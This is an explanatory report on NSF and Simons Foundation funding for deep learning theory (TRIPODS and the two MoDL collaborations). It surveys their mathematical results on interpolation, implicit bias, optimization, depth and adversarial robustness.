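# NSF Funding for Deep Learning Theory: TRIPODS, the NSF–Simons Collaborations (MoDL) and Mathematical Foundations of AI

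## What were the NSF–Simons deep learning collaborations, and where did they come from?

The NSF–Simons collaborations known as MoDL (Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning) were two teams of university researchers who set out in 2020 to explain mathematically why deep learning succeeds and where it fails. Their funding came from both the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that supports basic research, and the Simons Foundation, a private foundation in New York that supports mathematics and the sciences. NSF announced that each team would receive $10 million over five years. Peter Bartlett of the University of California, Berkeley, directed the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning (the Berkeley-led collaboration). René Vidal, then at Johns Hopkins University, directed THEORINET (Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal,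 Robust, Interpretable NETworks).

### The puzzle

A neural network is a function made of layers, and a "deep" network has many of them. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training changes these weights, the network's parameters, until the outputs match a set of examples. The standard training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. A trained network is judged by its generalization, meaning how well it predicts on data it was not trained on.

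Suppose a model predicts a number from two measurements using the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the parameters, and its only training example has measurements (1, 2) and correct answer 5. The model is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−3, 4). But on a new input, (2, 1), those three pairs give 10, 4 and −2. Nothing in the training data shows which of them is right.

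Gradient descent still converges to one particular perfect fit. Starting from (0, 0), with squared error and a step size of 0.01, it moves first to (0.1, 0.2) and then to (0.19, 0.38). The gradient is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so every step points along that input and the path ends at (1, 2), the perfect fit whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares. Nobody wrote this preference for small parameters into the method. Researchers call such a built-in preference implicit bias, or implicit regularization, after the statistician's word for a penalty that keeps a model simple.

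Now suppose the true answer was 4.5, and the recorded 5 included a measurement error of 0.5. The model has fitted the error too. Fitting the training data exactly, including the noise, is called interpolation. Large neural networks can interpolate and still predict well, although classical statistics taught people to avoid interpolation because a model flexible enough to fit the noise should predict badly on new data.

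In 2020, Vidal's team wrote in THEORINET's award abstract, which the grant database Grantome reproduces, that it was unclear why deep networks generalize at all or why simple training methods reach a good solution. In the example above, the error forms a smooth trough, so any downhill path reaches the bottom. But a deep network's error has many separate dips, and a method that only goes downhill could easily stop in a poor one. The team also wrote that the confidence scores deep networks give their answers are often wrong, with large mistakes likely on rare cases.

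### TRIPODS

NSF already had a program for roughly this kind of theory, called TRIPODS, which funded institutes that joined mathematics, statistics and computer science. It began with *Transdisciplinary Research in Principles of Data Science Phase I (TRIPODS)*, a solicitation, or public document setting out the program's aims, funding, rules and deadlines. The solicitation followed an April 2016 workshop where researchers from the three fields called for theoretical foundations in every part of data science. NSF acknowledged that its earlier spending on big data had not specifically targeted foundational principles.

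The plan had two phases. In Phase I, small institutes could ask for up to $500,000 a year for three years. Their leaders could then compete for a few larger, five-year awards in Phase II. At this point, NSF mentioned deep learning only at the end of its list of sample topics, as one of several areas of machine learning.

NSF expected to make eight to ten Phase I awards but made twelve in August 2017, worth $17.7 million in total. One went to Brown University, which announced it in *Brown awarded $1.5M to establish data science research institute* (2017). A year later, NSF awarded $8.5 million in add-on grants, called TRIPODS+X, to widen the institutes' scope; Georgia Tech won three of them. The second Phase I call, NSF's *Harnessing the Data Revolution (HDR)*, came out in 2019. It added electrical engineering as a fourth discipline, though a team needed only three of the four, and added fairness,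 transparency and interpretability to the sample topics. The call led to 15 projects worth $22.2 million, according to NSF's slides from a grantee meeting, *Harvesting the Data Revolution* (2022).

Phase II started in 2020, the same year as MoDL, when NSF gave $25 million to two institutes. Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the Foundations of Data Science Institute, and the University of Washington led the Institute for Foundations of Data Science with Wisconsin–Madison, Santa Cruz and Chicago. *Tripods Grant Renewed* (UW–Madison Department of Mathematics, 2020) reports that the second institute got $12.5 million over five years. Two more institutes followed in 2022 for $20 million, making four by NSF's count: EnCORE, led by the University of California San Diego, and IDEAL, led by the University of Illinois Chicago. A MoDL team's $10 million was therefore about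 as much as a Phase II institute received, but all of it went to deep learning.

One of the Phase I institutes of 2019, at Johns Hopkins, reads like an early version of THEORINET. Its applicants wrote, in the abstract that Grantome reproduces, that existing deep learning models "are not very interpretable" and were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are very slight changes made to an input so that the network's answer changes greatly. They proposed to study the generalization, optimization and approximation properties of feedforward networks, in which information flows one way from input to output. They also wanted to make models more interpretable, more robust and less dependent on labeled data. The grant ran from October 2019 to September 2022. The database entry lists $1 million but no lead investigator. A biography published by the machine learning conference ICLR lists Vidal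 as director of both the TRIPODS institute and the NSF–Simons collaboration.

The institutes reported their results at the October 2022 grantees' meeting, where each project had a minute or two to present. The slides are collected in NSF's *HDR2 from Harnessing the Data Revolution to Harvesting the Data Revolution* (2022). The University of Massachusetts Amherst reported 37 publications and six preprints. Iowa State presented a way to diagnose faulty deep learning programs by watching how their measurements drift during training and tracing the pattern back to the source code. Johns Hopkins listed more than 30 data science fellows, a master's program and a winter school on graph and deep learning. These are the grantees' own tallies, and the Hopkins list is generous because it includes a symposium from 2017 and dissertation awards from 2018, before the grant began. Some of the credit presumably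 belongs to the university's Mathematical Institute for Data Science, which Vidal also directed.

### The 2020 solicitation

NSF (2020) posted the MoDL solicitation, number 20-540, on January 30, 2020. It was a one-time call for two projects of up to five years. Letters of intent were due on March 27 and full proposals on April 30, so applicants had three months to assemble a team across four disciplines. Two of the NSF officers who handled inquiries, Tracy Kimbrel and Christopher Stark, had also done so for both TRIPODS Phase I calls.

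NSF set aside $10 million for the two projects together, and the Simons Foundation promised up to $10 million more. No project could spend over $2 million a year from both sources combined. Each winner would hold two awards of equal size, one from each foundation, and each foundation would apply its own rules to its award. NSF ran the review, and the Simons Foundation suggested reviewers and sent observers to the panels.

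Each MoDL project had to show substantial contributions from mathematics, statistics, electrical engineering and theoretical computer science, whereas the 2019 TRIPODS call had accepted any three of the four. The senior members of both teams also had to attend a yearly meeting at the Simons Foundation in New York, at the foundation's expense.

NSF justified the research by citing "the interpretability, reliability, stability, validation, and fairness of algorithms," which it called critical issues that required a joint effort from the four fields. Reliability played a smaller part in the selection. Beyond NSF's usual tests of scientific merit and benefit to society, the reviewers had to judge whether the research and training fitted together, whether the disciplines really worked jointly, whether the team had a vision for the foundations of deep learning, and whether its management and evaluation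 plans were sound. None of these extra criteria required a result about reliability, so a team could win with a proposal purely about why training works. The Berkeley-led proposal came close to being one.

### The two teams

The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists eleven researchers in the Berkeley-led collaboration and sixteen in THEORINET. Both collaborations included researchers from Berkeley and Stanford.

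| Institution | Berkeley-led collaboration | THEORINET |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Peter Bartlett (director), Bin Yu | Yi Ma, S. Shankar Sastry, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Stanford | Andrea Montanari | Emmanuel Candès |
| MIT | Alexander Rakhlin, Elchanan Mossel, Nike Sun | |
| UC San Diego | Mikhail Belkin | |
| UC Irvine | Roman Vershynin | |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Nathan Srebro | |
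| École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne | Emmanuel Abbé | |
| Hebrew University | Amit Daniely | |
| Johns Hopkins | | René Vidal (director), Mauro Maggioni, Joshua Vogelstein, Soledad Villar |
| University of Pennsylvania | | Alejandro Ribeiro, Edgar Dobriban, Robert Ghrist, George Pappas |
| Duke | | Guillermo Sapiro, Ingrid Daubechies, Rong Ge |
| Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München | | Gitta Kutyniok |

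Bartlett's team built its agenda on three hypotheses, and the small example helps explain the first two. One is that overparameterization makes optimization easier. If w₂ is fixed at zero, only one value of w₁ fits the data, but if both parameters are free, there is a line of solutions. More parameters would add more solutions. The team hopes that in a large enough network, a downhill path from almost any starting point leads to a solution.

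Another hypothesis is that interpolation is harmless when combined with implicit regularization. The model fits the noise, but the training method converges to a well-behaved solution among the many that do so, as gradient descent converged to (1, 2).

The last is about depth, which the team expected to let networks represent a wider range of functions through composition, the feeding of one function's output into the next. For example, two units of the common kind, which output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, can build a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two tents. Chaining ten copies produces 512 tents, or 1,024 straight pieces, from twenty units. In a network with a single layer of such units, each unit adds at most one piece, so the same graph would take more than a thousand of them.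 This example doesn't show whether real tasks have a structure that benefits from depth in this way.

The team wanted to study all three as general mathematical phenomena, and expected some of the results to contribute to statistics, for instance by giving a new view of older methods such as decision forests. It planned a shared postdoc program, exchange visits and a yearly summer school. The trade publication BigDATAwire reported that most of the activity would take place at Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, where Bartlett was associate director.

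THEORINET divided its work by subject, into four "thrusts":

- Analysis: measure what a given network can express, how far to trust its confidence, and how robust, fair and interpretable it is.
- Learning: design training algorithms with guarantees that they converge, reach an optimum and generalize.
- Design: find architectures that reflect known structure in the data or the task, such as geometry or a graph of connections.
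- Transferability: find ways of representing data that serve several tasks instead of one.

This plan is much closer to the concerns in the solicitation. In Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Duke Researchers Join National Effort to Demystify Deep Learning* (2020), Vidal complained that people mostly used deep networks as black boxes "without formal guarantees on their performance." The Pennsylvania group was thinking of physical systems in medicine, transport and manufacturing. Unlike with purely virtual AI, Ribeiro said, "The price of failure is steep" (Lerner, 2020, *Penn Researchers Join NSF-Simons Foundation Collaboration on the ‘Foundations of Deep Learning’*). Bartlett's team promised to clarify the limitations of current methods, but its abstract mentions neither robustness nor interpretability.

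THEORINET's success is also harder to judge than that of Bartlett's team. Bartlett's team made three claims, and a theorem or counterexample can count for or against each. THEORINET listed desirable properties and the mathematics it would apply to them (robust control, topology, information theory and much else), so almost any good paper on deep networks would fit somewhere. That breadth is not a fault in a research plan, particularly one with sixteen members.

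The published lists of THEORINET's partners differ slightly. NSF counted four institutions besides Johns Hopkins, while the Simons Foundation lists five. Pennsylvania and Duke also named five in 2020, but with the Technical University of Berlin in place of Munich, presumably because Kutyniok later moved. NSF may have deliberately left out the German partner, but it counted the two foreign partners on Bartlett's team, where its total of seven matches the Simons list, so a mistake is just as likely.

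Vidal moved to the University of Pennsylvania in January 2023 as a university professor, Penn Today and The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023) reported. He is still THEORINET's director, according to his biography on the Vidal Lab's *René Vidal* page.

### End dates and credit

Grantome's copy of the NSF record lists the Berkeley award as running from September 1, 2020 to August 31, 2025. That copy dates from the award's first year, so it would not show a later extension. THEORINET's entry has no dates. Some of the money may have lasted longer, since Duke University's *Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal, Robust, Interpretable NETworks (THEORINET)* page lists Duke's Simons-funded share as running from September 2020 to August 2026, a year past the original term. The two foundations administered their halves separately, so this does not establish that NSF extended its half.

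The best evidence linking a result to one of these grants is an award number in the paper's acknowledgements. NSF grantees use a standard sentence to acknowledge support, and it includes this number. The number is DMS-2031883 for the Berkeley-led collaboration and DMS-2031985 for THEORINET, where DMS stands for NSF's Division of Mathematical Sciences. The acknowledgement is the authors' own statement that the grant helped pay for the work, though a paper may well have several funders. It doesn't show how much the grant paid or whether the work would have happened without it.

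A talk at one of the annual meetings is weaker evidence. The first of these that both directors organized in New York, the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2021), was meant for members of the two teams. By the Simons Foundation's *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2025), the organizers were also inviting researchers who worked on related topics. A speaker might have had no MoDL money, or might have presented work funded by another grant. The same caution applies to papers by team members that carry neither number, because senior researchers usually hold several grants at once.

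## How far did the collaborations explain why deep networks train and generalize?

The collaborations explained a good deal about models much simpler than deep networks, but only some of those explanations apply to deep networks. Most of the relevant work came from the Berkeley-led team. Its results on interpolation and optimization are precise, though a few are evidence against the team's own hypotheses. The team made less progress on explaining the role of depth.

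### Interpolation

The work on interpolation builds on a theorem from before the grant. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when a linear model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. They acknowledged an older NSF grant and a Google award.

They studied the perfect fit with the smallest parameters, which is where gradient descent ended up in the two-parameter example. Whether this fit predicts well depends on how the inputs vary. Inputs with many measurements vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Let λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on be the variances in these directions, from largest to smallest, and set aside the first k. The effective rank of the rest is

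Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, Rₖ is simply their number, and if one of them dominates, Rₖ is close to 1. With n training examples and noise of variance σ², fitting the noise adds an error of order

σ² (k/n + n/Rₖ)

Here k is the smallest number for which the sum of the remaining variances is at least a constant times n times the largest of them. If no number well below n meets this condition, the added error is at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance.

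If 100 data points have inputs with one strong direction and 10,000 equally weak ones, then k is 1 and Rₖ is 10,000. Up to constants, the added error is 1/100 + 100/10,000, or 0.02 times the noise variance. With only 200 weak directions, it is 1/100 + 100/200, or 0.51 times the noise variance.

The weak measurements act like a fingerprint for each training example, so the model can fit the error in one recorded answer by attaching a correction to that example's fingerprint. With 10,000 weak directions, a new input's fingerprint typically overlaps with that one by about 1 percent, so only a ten-thousandth of the correction's variance carries over to the new prediction. A hundred such corrections together add 1 percent of the noise variance. With 200 directions, the typical overlap is 7 percent, and the hundred corrections add half the noise variance.

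The weak directions also have to be weak enough that the total variance is small compared with n times the largest variance. Otherwise, the guarantee for the real signal fails. In a space with infinitely many directions and fixed variances, satisfying both conditions requires the variances to shrink from one direction to the next at almost exactly the rate 1/k. Benign overfitting is much easier in a space with a large but finite number of directions.

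This doesn't directly apply to neural networks. A very wide network with a suitable random starting point behaves almost like a linear model during training, but Bartlett and colleagues pointed out that their assumptions about the inputs fail even for such a network. After the grant began, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin surveyed the theory in *Deep learning* (2021) and described benign overfitting in two kinds of two-layer network in this nearly linear regime. They conjectured that a realistic deep network also combines a simple part that predicts with a spiky part that fits the noise and does little harm. The survey acknowledges the Berkeley-led award.

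Gil Kur of MIT found a necessary condition for benign overfitting in a broader set of regression problems. The functions close to the true one must be almost as complex as the whole class the method chooses from, according to the Simons Foundation's *2021 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*. This is consistent with linear regression, where the model needs many ways to fit the noise while staying close to the true function.

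### Implicit bias and early stopping

In classification, unlike regression, gradient descent has no perfect fit to stop at. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 and the model's score has the correct sign on every training example. Doubling the scores still lowers the usual training loss, so the parameters grow without limit while their direction converges. In a linear model, it converges to the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the absolute value of the training score closest to zero, divided by the size of the parameters. Classical theory links a large margin to good generalization.

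Researchers had already extended part of this to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the parameters by a number *c* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *c*. Many modern networks don't have this property because they use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) listed the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks among the topics researchers did not understand well.

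Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who acknowledge the Berkeley-led award, closed much of this gap in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*. Their theorem covers networks that are nearly homogeneous once the parameters are large, including many with residual connections. It applies once the training loss has fallen below a certain threshold. From then on, the margin rises almost steadily, and the direction of the parameters converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but need not be the maximum.

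The convergence is also extremely slow. If M is the power in the definition of homogeneity and t is the training time, the size of the parameters grows like (log t)^(1/M). For M = 2, doubling the parameters could mean going from 1,000 units of training time to a trillion. Nobody trains for that long, so the limit may be a poor description of the networks people use. According to the Simons Foundation, Bartlett drew a similar conclusion at the 2025 annual meeting and turned to what happens before the limit is reached.

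Stopping gradient descent early can give better predictions than running it indefinitely. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied an overparameterized linear classifier trained on partly random labels. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. If it runs forever, the probabilities remain wrong by at least a fixed amount and the expected loss on new data becomes infinite. This happens because the parameters keep growing, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1. For example, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88 percent, and multiplying the parameters by five raises this to 99.995 percent without any new evidence. Since the labels are partly random, some of these near-certain predictions are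 wrong, and each wrong one adds a very large loss.

Fitting all the training labels (interpolation) can also reduce accuracy. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues proved that any classifier that interpolates needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible accuracy, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many. Other researchers have found classification problems where interpolation is harmless, so its effect depends on the setting.

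The right stopping time in these theorems depends on the true parameters, which nobody knows in practice. The theorems don't cover the usual way of choosing it, which is to check the error on examples held back from training. But Wu and colleagues do show that early stopping acts roughly like an explicit penalty on large parameters. At every moment, gradient descent is within 45 degrees of the solution that such a penalty would give, and their sizes differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. The paper acknowledges the Berkeley-led award and the TRIPODS institute at Berkeley and MIT.

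### Optimization

The hypothesis that overparameterization makes optimization easier has its clearest support in the nearly linear regime. Bartlett and colleagues' survey shows how gradient descent quickly finds a perfect fit there, even though the network's error surface is nonconvex. It also notes that wide networks behave quite differently when training starts from smaller, perhaps more realistic, parameters. In related THEORINET work, presented at the 2021 meeting, Vidal analyzed two-layer linear networks, in which the speed of convergence depends partly on the initial imbalance between the two layers' weights.

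The Berkeley-led team's most striking result on training is a proof that gradient descent can be faster with steps so large that the loss sometimes rises. Classical theory recommends steps small enough that the loss falls every time, but people who train neural networks often use larger ones. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges the Berkeley-led award, proves the speedup for logistic regression on separable data, meaning that some linear rule classifies every training example correctly.

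At first the loss surface is too curved for a large step, so gradient descent overshoots and the loss oscillates. The surface flattens as the loss falls, and once the loss is below 1/η, where η is the step size, the same step no longer overshoots. For large η, the oscillation lasts at most a constant multiple of η steps. After t more steps, the loss is of order 1/(ηt), ignoring logarithmic factors.

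A larger step size therefore makes the oscillation longer and the descent afterwards faster. For a run of T steps, a step size proportional to T balances the two. The oscillation then takes up at most half of the steps, and the final loss is of order 1/T². Wu and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which gradient descent can't reduce the loss faster than order 1/T if the loss never rises. Ten times as many steps would cut the loss about a hundredfold with the large step size and at most about tenfold without oscillation.

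With 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, the guarantee requires at least 12 million steps. Wu and colleagues suspected that this requirement was too strict, and in their experiment on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, training with larger steps did reach a lower loss.

Later work improved the theory. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, let the step size adapt to the current loss. With a margin of 0.1, about 100 steps can then make the loss arbitrarily small, and no method of the same general type can do fundamentally better on the hardest datasets. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, added a penalty on large parameters. Large step sizes reduce the number of steps needed from about κ to about √κ, where κ measures how stretched the loss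 surface is. If κ is 10,000, that is roughly 100 steps instead of 10,000.

Overparameterization helps here because data are usually separable when a model has more parameters than examples. But the loss in logistic regression has no bad local minima, so these results don't explain why gradient descent avoids them in deep networks. The results are also mostly about full gradient descent, which uses every example at each step. Wu and colleagues could not show a comparable gain for stochastic gradient descent, the method people use in practice, which uses one or a few examples at a time. They extended the theorem to two-layer networks, but only to ones so wide that they remain nearly linear.

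### Depth

The hypothesis about depth has the least support. In 2021, Bartlett and colleagues wrote that none of the results they had reviewed supported the idea that depth helps optimization or generalization. They thought depth probably mattered for representing natural functions compactly.

Elchanan Mossel, a member of the team at MIT, listed what a convincing theory would have to provide, in a talk recorded in the Simons Foundation's *2024 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*:

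1. A natural model of the data.
2. A way to draw inferences from such data without too much computation or too many observations.
3. A proof that these inferences require depth.
4. A way to learn the inference procedure efficiently from data.

Mossel's candidate is the broadcast model on a tree. The root has a hidden value, + or −, and each node passes a copy of its value to each of its children, with occasional errors, down to the leaves. The task is to infer the root's value from the leaves alone. This is a reasonable sketch of how a trait passes down a family tree, so the model arguably meets the first requirement.

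It meets the second as well, because a method called belief propagation quickly makes the best possible use of the leaves. It works upward one level at a time. Suppose that 10 percent of copies are wrong and that a node has two leaves, both +. Each leaf favors + by 9 to 1, so the odds that the node itself is + are 81 to 1. The evidence that the node's parent is + is weaker, about 8 to 1, because the copy from parent to node may also be wrong. A tree with 20 levels takes 20 rounds, much like a network with 20 layers.

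That doesn't prove that every good method needs 20 layers. If copying errors are rare, a simple majority vote over the leaves may work well enough. Mossel called the third requirement perhaps the hardest, because computer scientists find it very difficult to prove that a specific problem needs depth. In the talk's abstract, Mossel said only that recent papers "try to establish" all four requirements for the tree. The last two are best regarded as work in progress, and a tree of noisy copies is very different from images or text.

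### Behavior first seen in large models

Some of the later work looked for surprising behaviors of large models in the simplest models that would show them. One is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns a task only from a weaker model's answers and ends up outperforming it. The standard example is GPT-4 learning from GPT-2. Marko Medvedev, Nathan Srebro and four colleagues found the same behavior in random feature networks, which have two layers, of which the first stays random and only the second is trained. Srebro presented the result at the 2025 meeting, according to the Simons Foundation.

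The teacher has few units but unlimited correct data, so all its errors come from its small size. The student has many more units and is trained only on the teacher's outputs. Suppose the true function has size 1 and the teacher's squared error is 0.1. Since the teacher is the best fit that its units allow, its output contains 90 percent of the true function. The missing tenth contributes 0.1², or 0.01, to the error, and spurious patterns in the output contribute the other 0.09.

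The student learns strong patterns first. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern with strength ψ. If the true function has strength 1 and the spurious patterns have strength 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99 percent of the part of the true function that the teacher captures and 5 percent of the spurious patterns. Its error is about 0.011, roughly a ninth of the teacher's. If it trains forever, it also learns the teacher's mistakes and does no better than the teacher.

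In this example the student's error can't get below 0.01, because the student has no way to recover the missing tenth. Medvedev and colleagues proved more generally that the student's error is at least about the square of the teacher's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) then showed that a student can reach this limit when the true function has a single level of complexity. The proof assumes that the random features behave as if they were Gaussian. If the function mixes several levels, the student may not reach the limit, because each level needs a different stopping time. Oliveira and Paquette thank Srebro for suggesting the topic but list other funders.

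Another such behavior is grokking. A neural network learning modular arithmetic, such as addition on a 61-hour clock, may fit all its training examples long before its accuracy on new ones suddenly jumps to 100 percent. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced the same jump without a neural network or gradient descent. The group included Mikhail Belkin, a member of the Berkeley-led team.

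Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, uses a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. In each round, the method fits the training data exactly, measures which directions in the input affect the predictions most, and stretches the inputs in those directions for the next round. It was tested on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, where numbers wrap around as on a 61-hour clock. For all four operations, the training error was zero in every round, but accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100 percent.

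The features changed much more gradually, as the matrix of important directions developed a striped pattern that reflects the circular structure of the problem. Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. When they gave an ordinary kernel machine random features with such stripes, it learned the arithmetic easily. So a sudden jump in ability can result from steady progress that neither the loss nor the accuracy reveals. However, their two measures of this progress depend on hindsight, because one requires knowing that the stripes matter and the other compares the model with its fully trained version.

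The evidence that MoDL supported these two projects is weaker, because it comes only from talks. Srebro and Belkin presented the work at annual meetings. Parthe Pandit, another author of the grokking paper, had also spoken about kernel machines that learn features at a MoDL collaboration meeting in May 2023.

### Are the models too simple?

Unlike a random feature network, a commercial language model learns its own features. It also has many layers and trains on vast amounts of text, and the theorems above assume away most of this. The missing gain for stochastic gradient descent suggests that such assumptions can matter a great deal. According to the Simons Foundation, Belkin said in 2024 that researchers were "still far from understanding" how even two-layer networks learn simple problems like modular arithmetic.

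Srebro defends simple models on the grounds that they show which ingredients a behavior doesn't need. Random feature networks exhibit weak-to-strong generalization even though they have no pretraining and are nothing like GPT-4, so the behavior requires neither pretraining nor a large, complex model. The argument is sound, but it can only show what is unnecessary. GPT-4 may still outperform its teacher for a different reason, such as having already learned much of the task in pretraining.

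Belkin made a more ambitious claim in a talk listed in the Simons Foundation's *2023 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*, arguing that a fundamental theory of deep learning "may well be within reach." Belkin proposed studying infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyze, and building feature learning into the resulting algorithms. Recursive Feature Machines are an attempt at this. Belkin considers them a better model of emergent behavior than standard networks and a powerful prediction method.

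The best support for studying infinite width comes from Bin Yu's group at Berkeley, whose results apply directly to large models. Yu, Nikhil Ghosh and Soufiane Hayou studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, B could be 4,096 by 8 and A could be 8 by 4,096. LoRA then trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

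The group's theory shows that using the same step size for both matrices, as people normally do, is inefficient when the model is very wide. Each output of A adds up 4,096 terms, so many small changes can combine into a large one, whereas each output of B adds up only eight. B can therefore take much larger steps, and the group recommends that it does. The group also found that starting with random numbers in A and zeros in B generally works better than the reverse, although the correction starts at zero either way. Yu told the 2024 meeting that this advice came from both theory and extensive experiments, and anyone who fine-tunes a model can follow it by changing a setting or two. It makes training more efficient, but it doesn't explain why the fine-tuned model generalizes.

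## What did the collaborations contribute to making networks reliable?

The collaborations did more to explain why networks are unreliable than to make them reliable. The Berkeley-led team proved that ordinary training can produce fragile networks even when robust ones exist. THEORINET wanted guarantees for its new architectures, according to *THEORINET*, a project page from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. Its members obtained some guarantees, but mostly for small networks or one narrow property.

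### Adversarial examples

Networks can be easy to fool before any training. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that a network with random weights and ReLU units, the common kind that output zero below a threshold, is almost linear close to a given input if it has a fixed number of layers and their widths don't differ too much.

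Small changes to the inputs of a linear function can easily change its output a lot when there are many inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each about 1 in size, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The terms mostly cancel, so the output is typically about 1 in size. But someone who knows the weights can shift each input by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the output. Together, these shifts lower the output by 2, which is usually enough to make a positive output negative.

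The proof requires a limit on depth because an extremely deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input, which makes it hard to fool but useless. The paper acknowledges the Berkeley-led award. Yuchen Wu and Andrea Montanari, another member of the team, later removed the restriction on width and allowed other kinds of unit (Montanari and Wu, 2023, *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*).

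Trained networks aren't random, so their fragility needs a separate explanation. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) attributed it to implicit bias. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, on examples that are nearly at right angles to each other. Such training leads to networks that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and they proved that every such network is fragile on its own training examples. The paper acknowledges funding only from the European Research Council, so this was not a MoDL result.

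Their explanation can be illustrated with 10,000 training examples, each at distance 100 from the origin along its own axis, half labeled + and half −. A network with one unit per example can classify them all. If each unit has a threshold and responds only to inputs more than halfway to its example, flipping an answer requires moving the input by at least 50. Removing the thresholds and halving the weights leaves the outputs on the training examples unchanged, but a slight change to any example can now activate the other units. Moving an input by 0.04 along each of the 5,000 axes of the opposite class flips the answer, though the total change is only 2.8. Yet the network without thresholds is better by the margin criterion, because it produces the same outputs on the training examples with smaller parameters.

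Vardi then worked with Frei, Bartlett and Srebro on *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023), which covers new data as well as training data. The paper assumes that the data form well-separated clusters with nearly perpendicular centers. It proves that gradient flow, once the training loss is low enough, heads toward a network that predicts new examples well but is easy to fool. For example, if each input has 10,000 measurements and the data form 25 tight clusters, inputs have length 100. Ignoring constants, a robust network could withstand changes to an input of size about 100, but the trained network fails at about 20. The paper acknowledges the Berkeley-led award.

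The same adversarial perturbation, up to a change of sign, works on almost every input and on every network that gradient flow might approach. Experimenters had already seen both effects in real networks. Making the network wider doesn't remove the vulnerability. The data don't cause it either, because a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would be robust when the clusters are tight.

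These theorems also describe networks in the limit of very long training. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the step size until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples long before training reaches that point, so the theorems may identify only part of the cause.

THEORINET contributed a way to change a network's implicit bias by changing its units. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) considered two classes made up of hidden subclasses, as the even digits are made up of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The subclass centers are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Min and Vidal's normalized polynomial ReLU multiplies a unit's ordinary ReLU output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU.

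Suppose a class has four subclasses. A unit pointing at the average of their centers has a cosine of 1/2 with each center, so with ordinary ReLU its responses to the four centers total 2. A unit pointing at one center responds only to that center, for a total of 1. Early in training, units turn toward directions with a larger total response, so they end up pointing at the average. With p = 3, each response is cubed, so a unit pointing at the average gets only 1/8 from each center. Its total is 1/2, which is less than the 1 it would get by pointing at a single center.

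This makes a large difference to robustness. With 100 subclasses, a perturbation slightly larger than 0.1 fools the averaging network, whereas a network with a unit for each subclass withstands perturbations of up to almost 0.71. The guarantee holds with high probability when the data have many dimensions and little noise within each subclass.

Min and Vidal proved this for networks that they constructed by hand. They only conjectured that training finds these networks, with a partial analysis and simulations as support. *Feature Averaging* (2024) then proved the half of the conjecture that predicts fragile networks for ordinary ReLU, in a slightly different setting with the second layer fixed. According to the Simons Foundation, Vidal said at the 2025 annual meeting that the new unit ensures provable robustness without adversarial training, the usual defense of training on perturbed inputs.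 That claim goes further than Min and Vidal's theorems.

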